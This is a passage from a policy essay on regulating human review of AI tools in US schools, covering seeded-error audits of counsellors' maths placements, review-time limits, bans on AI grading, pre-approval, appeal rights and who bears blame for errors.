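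The first year would take longer. Two teachers would need about 17 hours to agree on the right course for the 50 seeded cases. An assistant would need another 13 hours to remove the recommendation and the counsellor's choices from the audited files, at five minutes per file. If the district reported on two groups of 100 students, the random sample would contain about 15 from each, and auditing 30 more from each would take 20 hours. The total would then be about 275 hours.

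At one minute per review, the reviews would take 17 hours and the total would fall from 225 hours to about 75. But a counsellor can hardly read a student's file in a minute, so her first choice would probably be a guess or a copy of last year's level. She would have little reason to stick to it once she saw the recommendation.

Suppose the tool makes 50 wrong recommendations, and the faster pace reduces the counsellor's detection rate from 90% to 30%. Another 30 students end up in the wrong course, and the district saves 150 hours, or five hours for each of those students. Most people would probably think it worth spending five hours to put a student in the right maths course. If the tool makes only ten wrong recommendations, the slower reviews prevent six wrong placements at 25 hours each, which is harder to justify.

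Those detection rates are invented, but the district could measure its own. The counsellor could review one batch at three minutes per file and another at ten, with 50 seeded errors in each. If she caught as many at three minutes as at ten, the district could safely raise the hourly limit.

The district could also try to make up for quick reviews by checking on students later. The Institute of Education Sciences' *Making informed 9th grade math placement decisions* advises schools to follow up after placement and adjust if necessary. This would help students who are struggling, but a student whose course is too easy may get excellent grades and go unnoticed.

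### Does the tool save enough time to pay for the rule?

Under this rule, the placement tool probably saves no time. A counsellor who placed all 1,000 students by hand at ten minutes each would also need 167 hours, and the rule adds another 58 for the audit and seeded cases. The tool is therefore worth having only if it makes placements more accurate, and the stored first and final choices would help show whether it does. Letting the tool place most students on its own would save time but breach a duty like Oklahoma's.

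AI could still save time elsewhere. In Gallup's *Teaching for Tomorrow* (2025), a survey of 2,232 US public school teachers, those who used AI at least weekly estimated that it saved them 5.9 hours a week. That comes to about 221 hours over a school year, so one such teacher would seem to save almost as many hours as the whole rule would take.

That comparison is too generous, because the teachers estimated their own savings and included tasks such as paperwork and making worksheets. Only 16% of all the teachers used AI at least monthly to grade or give feedback, and 12% to analyse student data.

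A randomised trial in 86 schools found a much smaller saving. The Education Endowment Foundation's *Does using Aila, an AI lesson-planning assistant, reduce the time teachers spend* reports that in autumn 2025 teachers with access to Aila spent about 49 minutes less a week preparing lessons. That would be about 30 hours over a school year, so covering the 225 hours would take the savings of seven or eight teachers. The trial may understate what AI can save in total, because teachers used Aila for only about 7% of lessons and both groups could use other AI tools. But it is disputed whether AI saves teachers time overall. In a survey of more than 400 teachers described in Education Week (2026), AI didn't directly reduce their workload.

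Teachers could use the time they save to work on the audit, but most of the work falls on counsellors, who are already stretched. The American School Counselor Association (ASCA) recommends 250 students per counsellor. ASCA (2026) put the national average at 371 in 2024–25. It put the average for elementary and middle schools at 571 to 694, based on the states that report those schools separately.

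According to ASCA's *State of the Profession 2025* (2026), middle-school counsellors spend an average of 11% of their time on appraisal and advisement, the category closest to course placement. In a working year of 1,400 hours, that is about 154 hours, less than the 167 hours the reviews would take. The same counsellors spend 13% of their time, about 182 hours, on tasks unrelated to counselling. Moving those tasks to other staff would be a more realistic way to make time for the reviews than hoping that AI will free it.

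A real district of this size would have several counsellors. If five of them shared the placements, each would need about 33 hours for the reviews. Each would also need her own 50 seeded cases, which would raise the total time for that test from 8 hours to 42. One file in five would then be a test, which might make the counsellors unusually alert. Having one or two trained counsellors review all the placements would take less time and probably give a more realistic result.

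### How the rule could fail

| Failure | Record that would show it |
|---|---|
| The counsellor copies the tool's recommendations | First and final choices in the seeded cases |
| The district relabels placements as low-stakes | Class lists with more students than the review log |
| Logs are missing | The tool's count of recommendations, compared with the number of complete log entries |
| The vendor withholds data | The contract, dated requests and the vendor's replies |
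| The district meets the threshold on average but not for one group | Audit results for each group, with the number of files checked |

A counsellor who can see the recommendations in another program before she makes her first choice might copy them. Suppose she gets 5% of files wrong on her own. Her first choice should then match the planted error in two or three of the 50 seeded cases. If it matches in 20, she is probably seeing the recommendations early.

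She might also choose honestly and then switch to the tool's answer whenever they differ, which would be visible in the log. *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (2026) describes a university experiment in which researchers kept a similar record. Teaching assistants received an AI draft of their feedback only after they had finished grading, and the researchers recorded whether they used it unchanged or edited it. Copying may also result from a lack of preparation. Ash and Senseman report in *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use* that only 18% of teachers surveyed in early 2026 had received formal guidance from school administrators on using AI.

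A district could easily evade the rule, without deleting any records, by calling the tool's output a "provisional timetable" and leaving it in place when term starts. If 1,000 students are taking ninth-grade maths but the review log lists only 940, an inspector should ask how the other 60 were placed. To discourage missing logs, the rule could also count any audited placement without a complete log as wrong.

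The district needs to solve the problem with the vendor's data before it buys the tool. The Federation of American Scientists recommends contracts that give districts the right to an independent audit and the right to terminate for material failures. ExcelinEd's model policy wouldn't help, because it doesn't cover placement tools. The district can also save its own copy of each recommendation when the tool issues it, instead of relying on the vendor's audit trail.

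Unequal results for one group are the hardest failure to detect, because the people who supply the reference judgement may share the bias. In *Unequal access to eighth-grade algebra*, Long, Kuhfeld and Peters (2025) looked at students whose fifth-grade results were in the top fifth and whose schools offered the course. Among these students, 84% of Asian students, 68% of white and Latino students and 60% of Black students took it. They also cite research in which teachers rated white students higher than Black and Latino students with similar test scores. Two maths teachers might therefore agree that a capable Black student belongs in the lower course, and the audit would record no error. Removing names and ethnicity from the files would help. The district should also compare placement rates for students with similar scores.

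These gaps arose under ordinary placement practices, which in most schools combine test scores, teacher recommendations and parents' requests. As a fallback, human-only placement could reproduce the gaps, so it needs the same audit and results by group as the tool. The district could instead fall back on automatically enrolling every student above a certain test score. Long and colleagues report that after central Texas adopted automatic enrolment, the share of high-achieving Black students who took algebra in eighth grade rose from 40% in 2014 to 70% in 2021.

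### Who could enforce it

The district could act fastest, because it can switch off the tool the same day, but it would be judging its own work. A new Maryland law requires every school system to have an AI coordinator, Sequeira reports in *As AI use in schools grows, lawmakers and districts scramble*. The coordinator could draw the audit sample, unless she had also chosen the tool and so had a reason to want it to pass.

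A state agency could collect the results and act on failures, as Utah already does with counsellor-to-student ratios. The Utah State Board of Education (2026) describes a rule under which the state collects these ratios from districts with funded counselling programmes. Districts that average worse than one counsellor per 350 students must submit a plan to improve. The ratio is easy to check, but an average can hide one overloaded school, and a plan by itself wouldn't move a student out of the wrong course.

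The Federation of American Scientists proposes a stronger rule for high-risk tools, which it defines to include those that affect placement. Districts would publish error and override rates every year, with override rates broken down by student group. Permission to use a tool would expire after three years unless the results justified renewal, so a district couldn't renew a tool if the records were missing. The Federation also wants independent evaluation, possibly by universities. An outside auditor could hold the answers to the seeded cases, and small districts could share an auditor.

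Parents would find it harder to enforce the rule. Saunders (2026), in *Florida adopts classroom AI rules requiring parental permission*, reports that under the state's new rules, parents must opt in before students interact directly with AI instructional tools. But a placement tool works from school records, and the student may never interact with it directly. Parents would have more influence if they could see the log entry for their own child. If it showed that the counsellor had first chosen advanced maths and then switched to the tool's recommendation, they could ask her why.

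### Weapon alerts and suspected cheating

Much of the rule doesn't work for weapon alerts, because safety staff can't judge an image before the software shows it to them and can't limit how many alerts arrive. The district would have to replace the hourly limit with a rota and a maximum response time, and check both with unannounced test alerts. Even if staff answered all 20 of 20 test alerts in time, their true failure rate could be as high as 14%. The district would need 59 tests without a failure to rule out a rate of 5%.

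A test should count as passed only if everyone who received the alert also learned of the cancellation, since this is where Baltimore County's system failed. The district could check every real alert afterwards instead of a sample, and publish the number of alerts and confirmed threats. To estimate how many guns the software misses, the district would need to stage tests with replica guns in an empty building.

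Districts that want a rule for suspected cheating will find little to copy in state guidance. *As students use AI to cheat, state guidelines offer teachers little help* (Altavena, 2026) reports that few states' AI guidance includes concrete strategies for preventing or detecting cheating.

A district could still make the teacher record her own evidence, such as earlier drafts or a conversation with the student, before she sees the detector's score. But it would have to replace the random audit with a test on essays of known origin. The strictest limit should probably apply to false accusations. To show that she wrongly accuses fewer than 2% of honest writers, a teacher would have to judge 149 honest essays without making a single accusation, which would take about 25 hours at ten minutes each. Testing 100 teachers would take about 2,500 hours. Sending every suspected case to a few trained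 reviewers, and testing only them, would take far less time.

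## Would a ban, a general standard or a stronger appeal right work better than a number?

A legislature can protect students from bad AI decisions without writing a numerical rule. It could require "meaningful" review and let regulators and courts decide what that means. It could ban AI from certain decisions, or make districts show that a tool works before they use it. It could also strengthen students' right to appeal, or accept that some tools need less human review than others.

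### When is precision worth the cost?

Legal theorists call "Decide at most six placements an hour" a rule, because a counsellor can know what it requires before she acts. "Review each placement meaningfully" is a standard, because a regulator or judge decides what it requires only after she has acted. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) argues that rules typically cost more to create, while standards tend to cost more to interpret and enforce.

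A state pays to write a rule once, but people have to interpret a standard every time they apply it. Rules therefore make most sense for decisions that are frequent and similar. Suppose a state spends $200,000 on timing real placements and agreeing on a workload limit. Without the limit, each district would spend an extra $2,000 a year on legal advice and disputes with inspectors. The rule would pay for itself in one year if the state had 100 districts, but would take 100 years if it had only one.

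Maths placements and essay marks are frequent, and the cases within each type are fairly similar. Suspensions are less frequent and more varied. A tasteless joke, a fight and a stolen phone raise different questions, so a number that worked for one would probably work badly for the others.

Even for placements, a number will be wrong in some cases. Ten minutes may be more than enough for a student whose grades and teachers all point to the same course, but far too little for one who arrives with records from two countries. A general standard lets the counsellor judge how long each file needs. But it also lets a hurried district decide that ten seconds is enough, and the district would have to defend that decision only if someone later challenged it.

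Another objection is that nobody knows enough yet to choose good numbers. Justin Reich, who studies digital media at MIT, told Sequeira that writing a guide to AI in 2026 was like writing one to aviation in 1905. He thinks lawmakers' current proposals could be out of date in two years. This is a good reason to let an agency set and revise the numbers instead of fixing them in a statute. It's a weaker reason to have no numbers, because a district has to measure something to learn how well its reviewers work.

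A precise rule can also set different numbers for different people. The American rule for Pap tests, for example, combines a national maximum with a limit for each screener. Kaplow treats how detailed a law is as a separate question from when its content is decided.

States disagree about who should do this work. At a New York hearing in December 2026, Melinda Person, president of the state's main teachers' union, asked for statewide guardrails. A deputy commissioner of the State Education Department replied that buying AI products was a local decision, according to WXXI News' *State lawmakers weigh testimony on use of artificial intelligence in schools* (2026). Kaplow's cost argument supports the union's position, because hundreds of districts would otherwise each pay to work out the same thing. But the same tool can perform very differently from place to place, so a state could design the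 test and let each district run it on its own students' files.

### Bans

On September 2, 2026, New York City announced restrictions that would keep most student-facing AI out of its elementary and middle schools and limit how teachers use AI. *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade* (Gould, 2026) reports that teachers would not be allowed to use AI for grading, managing crises or some decisions about students. *AI largely to be banned in NYC elementary and middle schools* (Haag) also reports the ban on grading.

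A similar bill in the Illinois General Assembly, Senate Bill 416 (the *Student Educational Technology Rights Act*), would make every district prohibit teachers from using AI to assign a score or grade "for any task that requires professional judgment". The Senate passed it 57 to 0 in May 2026, but it went back to the House Rules Committee ten days later, according to FastDemocracy's *EDUCATION-TECH*. Its sponsor, Robert Martwick, argues in the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Martwick’s measure to keep artificial intelligence from grading student work passes* that grading needs trained professionals rather than language models prone to hallucination and implicit bias.

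A ban has an advantage over review, because a teacher who never sees an AI mark can't be swayed by it. The district also doesn't need to plant errors or time anybody. But the Illinois wording still relies on a general standard, because someone has to decide which work needs professional judgement. A multiple-choice quiz presumably doesn't and an essay does, but a maths answer that earns partial credit for the method could go either way.

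How easily an inspector could detect a breach depends on who uses the AI. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 167*, as introduced, would forbid the state education agency to use AI to score written answers on state tests. An inspector could check compliance from one agency's contracts and scoring records. The cost would also be clear, since Texas would have to hire thousands more scorers and give up the savings from its scoring engine.

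A classroom teacher is much harder to check. She can paste an essay into a chatbot on her own phone and copy its grade into the gradebook. The grade looks the same whether she or the chatbot chose it, and the district's software has no record of the chatbot. Noelle Ellerson Ng of the School Superintendents Association made a similar point about students when she told Sequeira that schools can block tools on their own devices and networks, but personal devices get round this.

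*Setting guidelines for using AI in the classroom*, a Times Leader opinion piece mainly about students, argues that AI use continues under a ban but goes unmonitored. A numerical rule partly shares this weakness, because a review log lists only the outputs of tools the district knows about. But a numerical rule lets a teacher who finds AI helpful use an approved tool openly, while a ban gives her a reason to hide her use.

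Drafters also have to specify which software a ban covers. Days before term started in New York City, it was still unclear which tools the restrictions affected, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC’s new school AI ban explained* (2026). A ban can also achieve very little if it prohibits the wrong thing. A New Jersey bill would require teachers, counsellors, nurses and other school staff to be human beings, but it doesn't expressly stop them from using AI tools, according to Shore News Network's *New Jersey Lawmakers Move to Stop AI From Replacing Teachers*. A counsellor who approved 1,000 AI-generated placements without reading them would therefore still comply with the bill.

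How much a ban harms students depends on what it covers. In Education Week's *New York Restricts AI in Elementary and Middle Schools* (2026), Jean-Claude Brizard of the non-profit Digital Promise said that New York's poorer children would suffer because richer families will give theirs access to AI anyway. His argument is about students' own use of AI, and it doesn't show that anyone loses when a teacher marks essays herself. A ban only on AI grades could still allow AI-assisted comments, which helped economics students revise their essays in a randomised trial. A ban on AI in placement could do more harm if the tool was better than the counsellor, and a district would find that out only by testing both.

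### Approval before use

Ben Green doubts that officials can reliably correct algorithms. He would require an agency to justify a tool and show that its planned oversight works before adopting either. Most current proposals would require only part of this.

| Policy or bill | What someone has to check first |
|---|---|
| New York City's tool review | Privacy, safety and, for the high school pilots, room for critical thinking |
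| New York's proposed FOCUS Act | Evidence that a product improves learning |
| Texas HB 5282 | Independent verification that AI scoring is accurate and fair |
| Illinois SB 416 | District approval of each AI model, with no test specified |

Under New York City's review, more than 38 programs will lose their AI features if they don't meet the new standards, according to ConsumerAffairs' *New York City is putting the brakes on AI*. The details of the FOCUS Act come from Hudson Valley Post's *Major Classroom Tech Ban Proposed Across New York Schools*. The bill described in Texas Policy Research's *HB 5282* comes closest to Green's first demand because it would require a third-party evaluation of a scoring system. But none of the four clearly addresses whether a teacher would notice when the tool was wrong, which is Green's second demand.

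A failed purchase in Salinas, California, shows why it helps to test early. CFT's *Keeping classrooms human-centered* (2026), a report by a California union of teachers and other school staff, says the local high school district spent $107,350 on a pilot of CoGrader, an AI grading tool. Within a year, teachers concluded that its scores were less accurate than their own, and the district didn't renew the contract. The union gives no accuracy figures, and CoGrader might describe the pilot differently. The district could have asked the company to score 150 old essays and two teachers to mark them separately. At ten minutes per essay and $50 an hour, the teachers' marking would have cost about $2,500.

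The invented district could test its placement tool in the same way on 150 of last year's files. If the tool was as bad as District B's, about 30 of its recommendations would be wrong, and the district could reject it before any student was affected. If the tool looked good enough, the counsellor would take the seeded test, and the district would adopt the tool only if she made better placements with it than without it.

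Approval therefore needs numbers too. Someone has to decide how many wrong recommendations are too many and how many of them a reviewer must catch. Otherwise, approval can become a formality. CFT cites a news report that a school board in Chico, California, mistakenly approved AI-controlled cameras.

The main weakness of approval is that it happens only once, and the tool and the counsellor's alertness can change afterwards. A yearly audit can reveal these changes, but by then some students will already be in the wrong course.

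### What an appeal gives a student

A random audit can show roughly how many placements are wrong, but it leaves most students' cases unchecked. An appeal can help any student, and she can add information that isn't in the file. She might explain that her grades fell during an illness, or produce earlier drafts of an essay that a detector marked as machine-written.

For an appeal to work, the student needs to know that a tool was involved, why she got the result, and how to challenge it. Someone with the power to change the decision then has to consider the case from scratch. If that person sees the tool's recommendation and the first counsellor's approval before forming a view, they may just repeat the original mistake.

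Another Illinois bill, SB 3735, would provide some of this. The Illinois General Assembly's *Student Educational Technologies Rights Act* (2026) would let students and parents ask a human teacher to review any grade produced by AI or other automated scoring, and opt out of predictive analytics without academic penalty. If they used these rights, the school would have to provide a "comparable analog version" of what the technology offers, which for a dropout-risk score might mean a counsellor's own assessment. The bill went to a Senate committee in February 2026, and the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3735* (2026) showed no further action by April.

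The section that creates the right to review doesn't require schools to say which grades came from AI, so a student might not know she had anything to appeal. It also sets no deadline for the review and doesn't require the teacher to mark the work before seeing the AI's grade.

Few appeals don't prove that there are few errors. The number of successful appeals is roughly:

wrong decisions × share that families notice × share of those they appeal × share of appeals that succeed

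In District B, only six of the 190 misplaced students appealed and won. That could happen if families noticed 20% of the errors and appealed 20% of those, and 80% of the appeals succeeded.

Families also differ in how easily they can appeal. Robert Carroll, a New York legislator, told the December hearing that parents in wealthy Scarsdale have the political and economic power to protect their children, unlike parents in Rochester or the South Bronx. He was arguing for statewide safeguards, but the same inequality would affect who appeals. A district that relied on appeals alone might mostly correct placements for students whose parents knew how to appeal.

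### The case for less review

In May 2023 the US Department of Education recommended keeping humans in the loop whenever schools use AI. It compared good educational technology to an electric bike, which multiplies the rider's effort but leaves her in control, rather than a robot vacuum, which works alone. In *The Department of Education Shouldn’t Treat Human in the Loop*, an article for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, Diebold replied that people do oversee a robot vacuum by deciding where it runs and what kind of cleaning it does, but would gain nothing by helping it clean.

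Diebold's school example is an AI tutor for use after school. If an adult had to be involved at every step, the tutor would be useless to a student with nobody at home to help with homework, who may need it most. The argument is convincing for low-risk tools. A poor explanation of fractions can do some harm, but the student can ask again or check with a teacher the next day, and no teacher could approve every reply in time. A district could instead test the tutor before adopting it and read a sample of its conversations.

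Diebold's other example is less convincing as an argument against review. In 2018, Boston's public schools proposed using an algorithm from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to plan bus routes and school start times. Diebold says that early starts had fallen disproportionately on poor and minority students under the old, human-made system, and that the algorithm distributed the better times fairly across major racial groups. After strong public opposition, the district dropped the plan. The case is a reminder that human decisions can be unfair too. But officials can study a single bus plan for weeks, so requiring a person to review it would hardly have defeated the purpose of using an algorithm.

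Teachers' unions generally want more human control, though not necessarily more bans. CFT says it neither opposes nor supports AI in the abstract, and 75% of the members it polled in May 2026 thought it was important to prepare students to use AI effectively. It wants human-in-the-loop provisions for any educational technology in the classroom, with reviewers who have enough time and resources and can reject or change an output without retaliation. It also wants paid training, and it wants teachers, staff, students and parents to have a say in which tools districts buy.

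Diebold and CFT disagree about the default, but some of their disagreement depends on what "human in the loop" means. A teacher's right to correct or switch off an AI tutor wouldn't stop it from working in the evening, whereas a duty to approve each reply would.

CFT wants teachers to have enough review time, and a number could help secure it. A teacher who says she was too busy may struggle to prove it, but if the limit were six placements an hour, she could use the log to show that she was given more. The log could also worry her, since 69% of members in the union's poll were concerned about supervisors using AI to monitor or evaluate them. Time stamps and seeded errors need not involve AI, but they are still a way to monitor staff.

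### Who takes the blame?

Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a failure and so protects the system and the organisation behind it, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Khan asks who is liable if an algorithm recommends something harmful and a worker accepts it. The worker whose name is on the decision may have had no say in choosing the tool, no training in how it works and strong pressure to agree with it.

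A numerical rule can make this worse. Suppose it requires the counsellor to catch 80% of wrong recommendations, but the district gives her 200 files a day. If she misses half of the errors, the test shows precisely how far she fell short but provides no evidence against the manager who set her workload.

But numbers can also protect District A's counsellor. She corrects 45 of her tool's 50 errors, so five students end up in the wrong course with her approval on file. Each case alone might seem careless, but her measured detection rate of 90% shows that she is a very good reviewer and that preventing more errors would take a better tool or a second check.

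It therefore matters who has to meet each number. Under the illustrative rule, a counsellor "may decide at most six placements" an hour, so if her manager demands 1,000 by Friday, she would be the one breaking it. A fairer rule would bar the district from assigning more than that. Before blaming a counsellor who fails the seeded test, the district should have to show that it gave her the required time and training.

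Another option is to protect staff from liability when an AI system causes harm. According to Khan, a California bill, AB 2575, would do this for health workers. A school version would need to make the district or vendor liable instead, or an injured student could find that nobody was responsible. Khan also suggests union contracts as templates for review provisions. A contract could let the district use seeded tests to retrain staff and adjust workloads, but not to discipline staff without other evidence.

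### Combining the options

A general standard and a number work well together if the number is a minimum requirement. The counsellor would have to review no more than six placements an hour, and review each one meaningfully. If she left files open for ten minutes without reading them, she would meet the number but breach the standard. Some legislatures might instead make the number a safe harbour, so that anyone who met it automatically complied. Districts would like the certainty, but a reviewer who met the number without reviewing the files meaningfully would no longer be in breach.

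Audits can also show how well appeals work. In District B, a random sample of 150 placements taken after the appeal deadline would include about 28 wrong ones. With only six successful appeals across the district, about one of those 28 students would have won a change. The audit would show that appeals were leaving nearly all wrong placements uncorrected.

A district can't ban a use of AI and also set a review quota for it, but it can ban one use and set a quota for another. The table shows one possible division.

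| Decision | Main control | Useful addition |
|---|---|---|
| After-school tutoring | Approval before use | A sample of conversations |
| Essay marks and maths placement | Approval, then numerical limits and audits | An appeal decided without seeing the AI output |
| Suspected cheating | A ban on punishment based on a detector score alone | Time for the student to show how she wrote the work |
| Suspension | A ban on AI choosing the punishment, and a general standard for the person who does | Written reasons and an appeal |
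| Weapons alerts | A maximum response time, tested without warning | A review of every alert afterwards |

Small districts may not be able to afford all of this. A district with one counsellor and 40 placements a year could reasonably do without a placement tool, check every file by hand, and spend the money on a good appeals process.
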